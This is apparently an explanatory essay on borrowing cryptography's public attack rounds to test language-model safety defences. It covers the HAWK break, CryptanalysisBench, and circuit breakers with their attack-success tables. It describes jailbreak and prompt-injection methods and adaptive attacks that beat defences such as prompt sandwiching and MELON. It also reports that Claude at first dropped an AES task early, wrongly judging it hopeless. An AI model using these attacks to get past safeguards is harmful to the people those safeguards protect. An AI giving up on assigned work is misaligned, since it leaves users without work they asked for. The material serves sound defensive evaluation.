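# Public Attack Rounds for Language Model Safety Defences: What Carries Over from Cryptography

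## Background: attack testing in cryptography and in language models

A public attack round is a fixed period in which anyone may attack a fully published scheme or defence, under stated rules and with public results. Cryptographers, who design methods for keeping messages secret and proving who wrote them, use these rounds to learn which new schemes deserve trust. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have a similar problem but no settled practice of this kind. They train their models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as help making a weapon, and add defences against people who try to get around the refusal. When a developer reports that a defence stops nearly all attacks, outsiders such as regulators or companies about to build on the model have to decide whether to believe it.

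Past claims of this sort have often proved unreliable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Dismissing all such claims would also be a mistake, because some safeguards have held up under testing. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each breached for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell sound defences from weak ones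 without relying on the developer's word.

### Keys, signatures and Kerckhoffs's principle

A cryptographic key is a string of bits that determines how a known algorithm operates for a particular user. For example, the *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), published by the US standards institute NIST, specifies a digital signature scheme called ML-DSA, which descends from one of 82 candidates in NIST's three-round public evaluation. Like other signature schemes, it has three parts. Key generation produces a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer can give to anyone. Signing takes the private key and a message and produces a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns "accept" or "reject".

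An attacker on a signature scheme tries to produce a signature that passes verification without holding the private key. Cryptographers make this goal as easy as they can for the attacker, so that a scheme that resists these attacks also resists harder ones. Under the definition that ML-DSA is designed to meet, the attacker may first have the honest signer sign any messages the attacker chooses, and may study the results. The attacker then wins by producing one new valid signature on any message, even gibberish or a message the signer has already signed. This is easier than forging a signature on a particular contract, as a real forger would need to do. Anyone can check whether an attack worked by running the verification algorithm.

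Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system, including the algorithm, except its keys, so security must depend on the keys alone. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who proposed it in 1883 as one of six rules for military ciphers. In his version, the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, who gave cryptography a mathematical theory, later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

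The rule is meant to limit the harm from a leak. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains that any secret is a place where a system may break. A designer therefore wants few secrets, and wants those few to be easy to replace. An army that loses a key can issue another the same day. If it loses a cipher machine whose security depended on keeping the design secret, it must design, build and distribute a new one, and it may not learn of the loss until the damage is done.

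The principle concerns what a designer should assume and does not require publication. A government can design a cipher to remain secure if published and still keep it secret. The main reason to go further, by publishing the design and inviting attacks, is that designers are poor judges of their own work.

### Tokens, refusals and defences

Language models work on numbers, so software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers. From the embeddings of the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Someone typing into a chat window can only choose tokens, while someone with a copy of the model can set the embeddings directly to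 any values, including values that correspond to no text.

After initial training on large amounts of text, a model will continue a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further on examples of harmful requests being refused. This refusal training changes how the model tends to respond but usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to output that knowledge despite the refusal training.

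Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe attack testing of a language model as a short procedure. The attacker starts with a harmful request $P$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse, applies a transformation $T$, and collects the response $R = M(T(P))$. A judge, which may be a person or another model, then decides whether $R$ fulfils the intent of $P$. The judge is given $P$ rather than $T(P)$, because a transformation that hides the intent from the model might also hide it from the judge. The judge can still make mistakes, unlike the verification algorithm of a signature scheme.

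Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. The user is innocent, and an attacker plants instructions in something the model will process for the user, such as an email or a web page, to make the model leak data or delete files. Researchers build the same kinds of defence against both attacks.

Prompting defences leave the model as it is and add text around the input. Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any outside document, so that instructions planted in the document do not come last. Training defences change the model itself, often by training it on examples of attacks. Circuit breakers, a training defence from 2024, divert a model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful content. Filters are separate detectors, usually smaller models, that screen the input or the output. Xu and colleagues also count defences that intervene during generation,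 for instance by steering the choice of the next token away from unsafe continuations. All of these defences have drawbacks. Training defences require developers to retrain each model separately, a filter adds computation to every request, and a filter strict enough to stop well-disguised attacks will block some innocent users.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can therefore observe internal states and compute gradients. (A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input most increases a chosen score.) An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues subdivide black-box access by whether the service returns token probabilities along with the text. Attackers can use these probabilities to measure progress when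 the text alone may show only another refusal. White-box tests are more informative than black-box tests. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should withstand one with less, but surviving a black-box attack does not imply that it would survive a white-box one.

### Attack success rate and adaptive attacks

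Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack obtains the forbidden output. The rate depends on the attack, the choice of requests and the judge as much as on the defence. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is undefined until the tester specifies what counts as success, what range of harmful requests the sample represents and what conditions the attacker works under.

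Even the number of attempts can greatly change the reported success rate. If a single attempt at a request succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A tester could honestly report either 1% or 63% for the same model.

The choice of attack can matter even more. Many developers test against a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. Such a list can miss weaknesses in a defence, as Nasr and colleagues found when they tested prompt sandwiching and a similar defence that marks off trusted text with special delimiters. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to hijack a model that can send messages and change files. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The researchers then searched for attacks against these specific defences,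 using a language model to propose variations on attack texts and a program to keep those that scored best. The success rate rose above 95% against both defences.

Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, which helps if the planted text distracts from that task. An attacker who knows this can present the malicious action as a step that the task requires, and the reminder then does nothing to stop it. Human attackers in the same study found the defence no harder to beat, and produced 178 successful attacks on it. A list of attacks that predates a defence cannot contain attacks designed around it, so a low attack success rate on the list mostly shows that the defence handles attacks its designers could already have seen.

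An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues considered it the most important part of any evaluation, and thought testing with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Researchers have tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so these attacks may well fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to the defence's strength. Random testing can also miss rare failures that an attacker would deliberately search for. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails.

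Adaptive attacks do not always defeat a defence. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence against prompt injection stopped 94% of injected instructions from a fixed list, and still stopped 87% when its designers set purpose-built attackers on it. One part of the system, a boundary on what untrusted text can authorise, comes with a proof, and all 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action failed. But the designers supplied the attackers for the unproved part, and an outsider cannot tell from the 87% how inventive those attackers were, which is a milder form of the original problem.

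### Open design in machine learning

Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies deliberate attacks on learning systems, adopted the rule of open design from computer security well before chatbots became common. For years the field worked mainly on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with small changes to the pixels. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) examined how each of the classic design principles set out by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder in the 1970s applies to learned models. Papernot argued that hiding a model gives little protection, because an insider may leak it or somebody may recover it from a device. Even without a copy, an attacker can send the hidden model many queries, train a substitute on the answers and look for attacks on the substitute. These attacks often work on the original because different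 models tend to make the same errors.

A year later, Carlini and colleagues cited Kerckhoffs directly. They allowed a defender to keep some information secret only if the defender could easily replace it and an attacker could not extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness on each query meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

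Some defences for language models still rely on keeping their design secret, which is a less durable kind of secrecy. One called MELON runs the model twice on the same outside document, first with the user's real request and then with a harmless instruction to summarise. If the same action turns up in both runs, the document must have prompted it, and the defence raises an alarm. This relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Nasr and colleagues reached 76% success without using any knowledge of the defence, and 95% once the attacker knew the full design. The stronger attack used text that had no effect whenever the task was to summarise. Rewording the defence's summarising instruction would probably not have helped much, since the attack exploited the design.

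Machine learning researchers have long accepted the principle, but Nasr and colleagues judged that adaptive testing of language model defences had fallen behind the standard of a decade earlier, with developers reusing fixed lists of attacks or running generic ones on small budgets. One reason is that good attacks on language models are slow and expensive to find. Another is that the designer, who is best placed to look for them, has just spent months trying to make the defence work. Papernot noted that an attacker generally has less work to do when the defender has to commit first, as anyone who releases a model does. A public attack round deliberately reproduces that order. The designer commits to a defence, and then people with no stake in the design attack it. Even if Kerckhoffs was right, such rounds may not improve on what developers do now.

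Cryptographers can draw on formal proofs in public attack rounds, but they also rely on evidence from failed attacks. NIST (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning, notes that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms with formal proofs of security under certain conditions, while most protections for learned models are empirical, and people adopt them because they appear to work. However, the security of ML-DSA rests on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and nobody has proved these problems hard. The 2024 standard describes them, for suitable parameters, as intractable for the best known techniques, and the scheme as "believed to be secure". That belief is based in good part on capable people having tried and failed to break such schemes, and a public round for language models would have to produce the same kind of evidence.

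NIST's rounds offer a pattern for publicly testing language model defences, and circuit breakers can serve as a test case because they have a published claim and a history of outside attacks. First, the developer states a claim precisely enough for an attack to refute it. The organisers then choose the attacks, including attacks on embeddings that may not correspond to any text, and set a budget for them. They must do this without a security parameter, which lets a cryptographer say how much work a break should take. The attack phase follows, with rules on access and disclosure. The last step is to interpret the results, including the attacks that failed.

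## How NIST's public rounds find broken schemes

NIST has used public rounds since the late 1990s, when it held a competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher of its kind. In December 2016 it began a similar search for algorithms that would resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds one large enough. NIST chose three signature schemes from that search, ML-DSA, Falcon and SPHINCS+. ML-DSA and Falcon both depend on structured lattices, so a single mathematical advance might weaken both. In 2022 NIST therefore asked for additional signature schemes, preferably ones not based on structured lattices. The search for these additional schemes is still running, and in July 2026 it lost one of its strongest candidates to an attack found by an AI model.

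### From the call to the status report

NIST published its call for schemes in September 2022, with the criteria for judging them. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) lists these in order of importance: security, then cost and performance, then characteristics such as flexibility and simplicity. A new scheme also had to offer enough to justify adding it to the existing ones. A lattice-based scheme needed at least one large performance advantage over both ML-DSA and Falcon.

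Each team then had until 1 June 2023 to submit a written specification, reference and optimised code, statements about patents and other intellectual property, and known-answer tests. These tests pair fixed inputs with the outputs that correct code should produce, so outsiders can check that the program they are attacking correctly implements the candidate. A security proof was optional, but teams had to summarise the known attacks on their own scheme and estimate how much computation each would take. NIST also asked them to place the scheme in one of five security categories. The computation estimates gave attackers specific claims to refute by finding attacks that needed substantially less computation.

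NIST received 50 packages and accepted 40. At this stage it checked only that they were complete and proper, and did not consider doubts about security. It posted the packages online in July 2023 and invited comments from anyone. According to the candidates' web page, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, NIST publishes all relevant comments in full. Designers therefore cannot settle an awkward finding privately with NIST.

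During the 15-month first round, cryptographers broke some parameter sets of a scheme called SNOVA. A parameter set is a choice of key size and other numbers proposed by the scheme's designers. The designers changed the parameters, and a new attack followed. Some of the original sets survived both attacks, and these had the smallest public keys. NIST doubted SNOVA's security more than that of similar candidates but kept it for further study. A successful attack does not always eliminate a candidate, since it may break only some parameter sets or expose a flaw that is easy to repair.

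In October 2024 NIST advanced 14 candidates, one of them a merger of two submissions, and dropped 25. Alagic and colleagues focused on why NIST kept the 14, so their report is a poor guide to how many of the 25 had been broken. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the usual rate. Of its 183 candidates, which come from four NIST competitions and include nearly all the losers, 47 (about a quarter) had known practical breaks. NIST had eliminated all but one of the 47 in the first or second round. The figure covers only attacks that someone could actually run, and it includes breaks found after a competition had ended, so it does not measure exactly what the rounds caught.

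After another 18 months, nine schemes remained. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), the third round will take about two more years. A second status report, by Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026), describes the selection process. The organisers apparently could not take attackers' attention for granted. In December 2025, Liu (2025) posted *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* to NIST's public mailing list to encourage more attacks, especially on schemes that had changed a good deal during the round. Liu also asked for reports of errors in specifications and proofs, and pointed out that earlier attacks had helped to correct mistakes in schemes that NIST went on to standardise.

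Designers may repair their schemes between rounds, within limits. Under NIST's *Guidelines for tweaks for the Onramp Round 3 Candidates* (2026), teams had until 14 August 2026 to submit revised packages, each with a document listing the modifications. NIST expected these to be minor unless it had asked for larger ones, and warned that significant changes might mean a scheme was not mature enough. Strict limits make sense because each failed attack is evidence about the version attacked, and some of that evidence no longer applies after a redesign.

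### HAWK

HAWK entered the competition in 2023 as a lattice scheme with keys and signatures about as small as Falcon's, and sometimes smaller. It could also avoid the floating-point arithmetic that Falcon uses. Many people regarded it as Falcon's successor, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of workshop slides.

HAWK's keys are derived from a basis for a lattice, which is a set of vectors that can be added and subtracted to reach every point of the grid. The same lattice has many bases, and short ones are much easier to work with. HAWK's secret key is a short basis, written as a matrix $B$. The public key is the matrix $Q = B^*B$, where $B^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $B$. Roughly, $Q$ records the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them, but not the vectors themselves. An attacker who finds any matrix $B'$ of the right kind with $B'^*B' = Q$ can sign messages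 just as well as the owner. The designers proposed two sizes for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, and a smaller one, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers.

NIST kept HAWK after the first round for its performance, but observed that its security argument relied on less familiar problems than Falcon's and asked people to study them. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, recount that Luo and colleagues had already broken one of these assumptions in its original form, and that the HAWK team had then amended the definition. Van Gent and Pulles, who was himself a member of the HAWK team, also warned that if an attacker knew a nontrivial automorphism of the lattice (a symmetry beyond the obvious ones that maps the lattice onto itself), key recovery would become so much faster that HAWK would lose half its bits of security. They did not have such a symmetry, so HAWK was still safe as far as anyone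 knew.

HAWK passed the second round too, and by May 2026 it was the only lattice scheme left. Besides ordinary resistance to forgery, its specification claimed a set of extra properties that should hold even against someone who chooses a malicious public key. In June, Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted three of these properties by constructing degenerate public keys under which a signature consisting entirely of zeros would pass verification almost regardless of the message. HAWK's own key generation would never have accepted such keys, but its verification code did not check for them. The result was limited, and the flaw can probably be repaired.

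In June Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, privately told HAWK's designers about a much more serious attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and access to published papers. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was no expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. At one point, one copy rejected an idea as infeasible while another found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

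The idea was to find the missing symmetry. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the attack in three steps. The entries of $B$ come from a number system generated by a root of unity $\zeta$, a complex number some power of which equals 1. Replacing $\zeta$ by $-\zeta$ throughout turns $B$ into another matrix, $\tau(B)$. The attacker wants the matrix

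$$V = B^{-1}\tau(B),$$

which measures how far the secret basis changes under this replacement. Nobody can compute $V$ directly without knowing $B$. However, $V$ satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients depend only on the public key. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice of dimension $n$, where $n$ is the number in the scheme's name, and $V$ is one of its shortest vectors. So the first step is to compute this lattice, the second is to find its shortest vectors, and the third is to use $V$ as the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles had asked for and recover a working key.

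The new attack is faster because of its second step. The time needed to search for short vectors grows exponentially with the dimension of the search. The best earlier attack on HAWK-512 needed searches in blocks of dimension 452, by the designers' estimate, while the new one needs dimension 257. For HAWK-256, the expected number of operations fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Straznickas and Weis estimate that breaking HAWK-512 takes $2^{108}$ elementary logic operations, down from $2^{150}$, and that breaking HAWK-1024 takes $2^{182}$, down from $2^{288}$.

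Anthropic published the attack and announced it on NIST's mailing list on 28 July 2026. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next day, after confirming that the attack roughly halved the block size needed to recover a working key (The Hacker News, 2026). Nobody could have used the attack against HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024, since even $2^{108}$ operations are far beyond any computer. Doubling the parameters would have restored the lost security, but the designers judged that this or any other straightforward repair would make HAWK uncompetitive. They had little choice but to withdraw, because under the published criteria a lattice scheme had no reason to be in the competition without a large advantage over ML-DSA and Falcon.

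NIST's earlier competition also had a late break. SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, had reached the fourth round when researchers found an attack that completely invalidated its security claims. The attack took about an hour on a laptop. SIKE revealed extra information about the secret so that the two parties could reach the same key, and the attack exploited that information. Attempts to patch the scheme failed. SQIsign, a signature scheme from the same branch of mathematics, does not reveal this extra information and remains in the current competition.

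HAWK had by then been open to attack for three years, and most of the pieces of the attack that broke it were already public. The algorithm for the shortest-vector step dates from 2023, and van Gent and Pulles had published the last step in 2025 with a clear statement of what was missing. NIST had even asked for more work on the relevant problem in its second status report, while noting that existing techniques appeared not to apply. HAWK's survival through two rounds was evidence that the attack was hard to see, but it also partly reflected how few people had looked in the right place, and the competition could not separate the two.

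### Weakened targets and safety margins

HAWK's designers included HAWK-256, a small version not meant for use, so that attackers could run a complete attack on it and show whether their method works before anyone trusts a calculation about the larger versions. Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of schemes that nobody expects to break, because those attacks can succeed. The gap between the strongest version they can attack and the real scheme serves as a safety margin.

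AES shows this most clearly. It encrypts a block of data by repeating the same scrambling operation, called a round, and AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, uses 10 rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attack on five rounds takes about $2^{16}$ steps, which is trivial for a computer. Six rounds take about $2^{40}$ steps, which is still feasible. Seven rounds, three fewer than the full cipher, take about $2^{100}$, which is infeasible in practice.

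Anthropic's second result improved an attack on the seven-round version. The attack assumes that the attacker can have about $2^{105}$ messages of their choosing encrypted under the unknown key. It works from both ends of the cipher, storing a large table of intermediate values computed from one side and looking for matches from the other. At one stage the attacker had to try 256 possible values before looking anything up. Mythos Preview found a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer needs to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other improvements the attack became 200 to 800 times faster.

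That is respectable progress on one of the world's most closely studied ciphers, but it barely reduces the security margin. A factor of 800 is less than $2^{10}$, whereas going from six rounds to seven made the attack about $2^{60}$ times harder. Practical attacks still reach only six rounds. Results like this are useful because they let people track the margin over the years. If attacks on AES-128 reached eight rounds and then nine, its users would have time to switch to another cipher before anyone could break all ten.

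Anthropic reported a larger improvement in attacks on another cipher, LEA. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is still safe from this attack, but LEA users learned more about their security margin from it than AES users did from the seven-round attack.

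Attacks on a weakened target provide only limited evidence about the full scheme. Security does not decline smoothly when a designer removes rounds or shrinks keys, as the jump between six and seven rounds of AES shows. At some point a scheme may collapse, and an attack that exploits the collapse may be irrelevant to the full version. Fluri and colleagues also found that shrinking a scheme can introduce new bugs. In one of their reduced hash functions, the later parts of a message no longer affected the output. HAWK-256 was a good target partly because the attack follows the same steps at every size, and Straznickas and Weis could prove how the difficulty grows.

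### Checking a claimed break

Anthropic's two results took very different amounts of effort to check. The HAWK attack has an expected running time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The released program takes a public key, recovers a working secret key, signs a message with it and verifies the signature with NIST's reference code. A sceptic can test the program on a fresh key. The figures for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 require some trust in a proof and a cost model, but the working attack on the small version makes it hard to believe the method is mistaken.

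Nobody can run the seven-round AES attack in full. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's code performs a complete key recovery only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For seven-round AES, it measures parts of the attack and projects the total from them. The model came up with the main idea and refined it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. They were not cryptography specialists, which probably slowed them down. Even so, this suggests that checking will become the slow part of a public round once models can easily produce plausible attacks.

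Wrong attacks are a real drawback of public rounds, as HAWK's last weeks also showed. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an algorithm that would recover the secret key in polynomial time, so larger keys would have given little protection. This would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's attack, but it depended on four heuristics, which are unproved assumptions about numbers. Saarinen (2026) used AI tools to implement the algorithm and found that it stopped working as the dimension grew. The experiments helped to trace the fault to the fourth heuristic, and Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues acknowledged the finding. Saarinen's rebuttal appeared in a public archive on 5 July, more than three weeks before HAWK fell to a different attack.

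So a public round has to test attacks as well as schemes. If the HAWK team had withdrawn after the first alarming paper, it would have done so for a bad reason. Working code is the fastest way to settle disputes over whether an attack works, and AI tools seem to be making that code easier to write.

### Language models as attackers

One successful attack on HAWK might have been luck, and the company that found it also sells the model. Fluri and colleagues, from several universities and Anthropic, built a broader test called CryptanalysisBench, with 191 tasks drawn mostly from past NIST competitions. In each task, a model receives a scheme's source code and tries to write a program that breaks it. A separate program holds the keys and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The testers check each submission by running it again with fresh keys. If the attack could succeed by guessing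 between two answers, it must be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which random guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts.

The tasks fall into two tiers. The first has 49 schemes with known practical breaks. The second has 142 schemes, and the researchers found published practical attacks on only four of them. They tested the second tier at full strength and in three reduced versions, aiming for attacks that would take $2^{30}$ to $2^{40}$ operations at the easy level and up to $2^{80}$ at the hard one. Five models took part, with two attempts per task, and a scheme counted as broken if either attempt succeeded.

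| Model | First tier | Second tier, easy | Second tier, medium | Second tier, hard | Second tier, full strength |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

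The high scores in the first tier are the least surprising, because the models may have read about the attacks during training. But they did more than recite them. A practical attack on the function underlying AIMer, a Korean scheme, appeared in a May 2026 paper, after the models' reported training data ended. Several models still broke it when they could collect enough data, using methods that differed from the paper's main one. No model broke SIKE, although the attack on it is well known. Models that failed in this tier had usually found the right weakness but run out of time turning it into working code.

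The models together broke 14 schemes at full strength (last column of the table). Ten of these breaks exploited mistakes in the reference code, such as a pointer error that skipped parts of a message. Two more exploited gaps in the specification, and only two schemes had flaws in the design itself.

SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating data on small devices, omits a scrambling step when the message is empty. The language models Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that this allows an attacker to recover the full 128-bit key with two queries. KINDI, a candidate in the search for quantum-resistant algorithms, leaves out a computationally intensive safety check because its submission contained a proof that the check was unnecessary. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong and used the error to recover the key. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported either flaw before.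 Both schemes had been through a public round, so the lack of earlier reports from human attackers was weaker evidence of security than it seemed.

A failed attack by a model deserves similar caution. When Anthropic first set Claude to work on AES, it did not seriously try because it believed that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. Its early runs ended with reports that there was nothing easy to find. In a few short messages, a researcher told it to stop looking for easy results and keep to the target, and within days it had the new idea. An organiser who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failed attack by a capable attacker, even though Claude had barely started.

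Access to models is also a difficulty. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they could use Mythos 5 only through their collaborators at Anthropic. If the strongest attacks need models that most cryptographers cannot use for this purpose, a public round is not fully open to them. Still, $100,000 is not much to spend on examining a scheme that may protect data for decades, and designers could reasonably commission such an attack before submitting it.

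### What makes the rounds work

Five features seem to explain most of the rounds' success at finding broken schemes. First, the submission package fixes a specification, code and test values, which designers may change only at set times and with a list of the changes. SNOVA's history would be impossible to interpret if its designers had been free to change it after every attack without telling anyone.

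Designers must also state how much security they claim. HAWK-512 was considered broken because the attack needed $2^{108}$ operations, far fewer than the claimed $2^{150}$, although neither number is possible in practice. If the designers hadn't stated the larger figure, they could have correctly replied that nobody had forged a HAWK-512 signature. Dao's result depended even more directly on the wording of the specification.

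Third, outsiders can check a break without relying on the designer's opinion. This is easiest when the attack runs in full, and weakened targets are used largely to make that possible.

Attackers also publish under their own names and get credit for good attacks. Many of them design schemes as well. Ward Beullens, for example, belongs to the teams behind three of the remaining candidates and wrote or co-wrote attacks on Rainbow and WalnutDSA, two schemes from the earlier competition. Pulles was able to publish a warning about HAWK while working on it. Researchers will report more flaws if finding one in their own design counts as an achievement rather than an embarrassment.

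Finally, a break can end a scheme's candidacy. NIST may drop the scheme, and its designers have little reason to continue if the repair has too many drawbacks. The prospect of becoming a standard attracts designers and makes their schemes worth attacking. Because NIST chooses before anyone relies on the winner, a break at this stage also does little harm. HAWK's designers lost years of work when it was withdrawn, but nobody had to replace any keys.

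## Circuit breakers: what was claimed and what independent tests found

Circuit breakers never went through a public attack round, but their designers published enough for outsiders to attack them. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) introduced the defence and reported that it cut the success rate of a wide range of attacks by roughly 90%, with almost no loss of usefulness. The researchers worked at the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Gray Swan released code and trained models in July, and by the end of that month two outside researchers had an attack that succeeded on every request they tested.

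### How circuit breakers work

Each layer of a language model turns the numbers for every token into a new list of numbers, called a representation or internal state. These states carry information about what the text means and what the model is likely to write next. An attacker who gets a model past its refusal can make it write the harmful answer. To prevent this, Zou and colleagues tried to disrupt the model's internal states while it writes harmful content, so that it cannot continue.

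Representation Rerouting uses two sets of example text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers generated by an uncensored language model, excluding examples that closely resembled requests in the test benchmark. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Models that already refuse well, such as Meta's Llama 3, required changes to the training data. A harmful request puts such a model in the state that precedes a refusal, but the designers wanted to disrupt the state in which it complies. They therefore removed the requests from the training examples and kept the harmful answers, so that the model would process the answers as if it had already begun to comply. They also added refusals to the retain set to keep the existing refusal training intact.

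Training uses two copies of the model. One copy, $M$, stays frozen. The other, $M_{cb}$, has small trainable matrices added to its layers. At each step the training program takes some harmful text $x_s$ and some harmless text $x_r$, runs both through both copies, and computes

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{M}(x_s),\, \mathrm{rep}_{cb}(x_s))\big)$$

$$L_r = \lVert \mathrm{rep}_{M}(x_r) - \mathrm{rep}_{cb}(x_r) \rVert_2$$

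$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_r$$

Here $\mathrm{rep}_{M}(x)$ and $\mathrm{rep}_{cb}(x)$ are the internal states of the frozen and the trained copy on text $x$. The cosine of two states is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The copies start out identical, so the cosine starts at 1. Training lowers the rerouting loss $L_s$ by turning the trained copy's state on harmful text away from its original direction. Once the two states are at right angles, $L_s$ is zero and turning further cannot lower it.

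The retain loss $L_r$ is the ordinary distance between the two copies' states on harmless text, so lowering it keeps those states as they were. Training reduces the total loss $L$. Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Over the run, the weight on rerouting falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$, while the weight on retention rises from almost zero to $\alpha/2$. Training therefore mainly disrupts harmful states at first, and preserving harmless ones counts for more later. Zou and colleagues used 150 steps, set $\alpha$ to 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral, and compared states at layers 10 and 20. This took 20 minutes on one GPU.

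After this training, harmful text puts the model into internal states that its later layers never learned to use, and the model tends to produce gibberish. In one check, the designers gave the retrained Llama 3 the opening of an answer that contained drug-making instructions. While the model was still reading that opening, its states from layer 10 onwards diverged sharply from those of the original model.

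Zou and colleagues expected circuit breakers to protect a model against any attack. A developer who trains a model to resist known attacks has to hope that new ones will resemble them. Circuit breakers are instead trained on harmful outputs, which every successful attack must produce. The designers argued that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it", so a developer would not need to predict which attacks would be used.

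This is a good argument if the model can write harmful content only through states like those in the training examples. But nobody had proved that, and an attacker with the weights can search for inputs that produce the same content through different states. The protection also depends on which harms the examples cover. When the designers trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted its own category well, but its resistance to the others depended on how similar they were to the one it was trained on.

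### The original tests

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They used a language model to judge the outputs and checked its judgements by hand. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

| Attack | Mistral, refusal training only | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3, refusal training only | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
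|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
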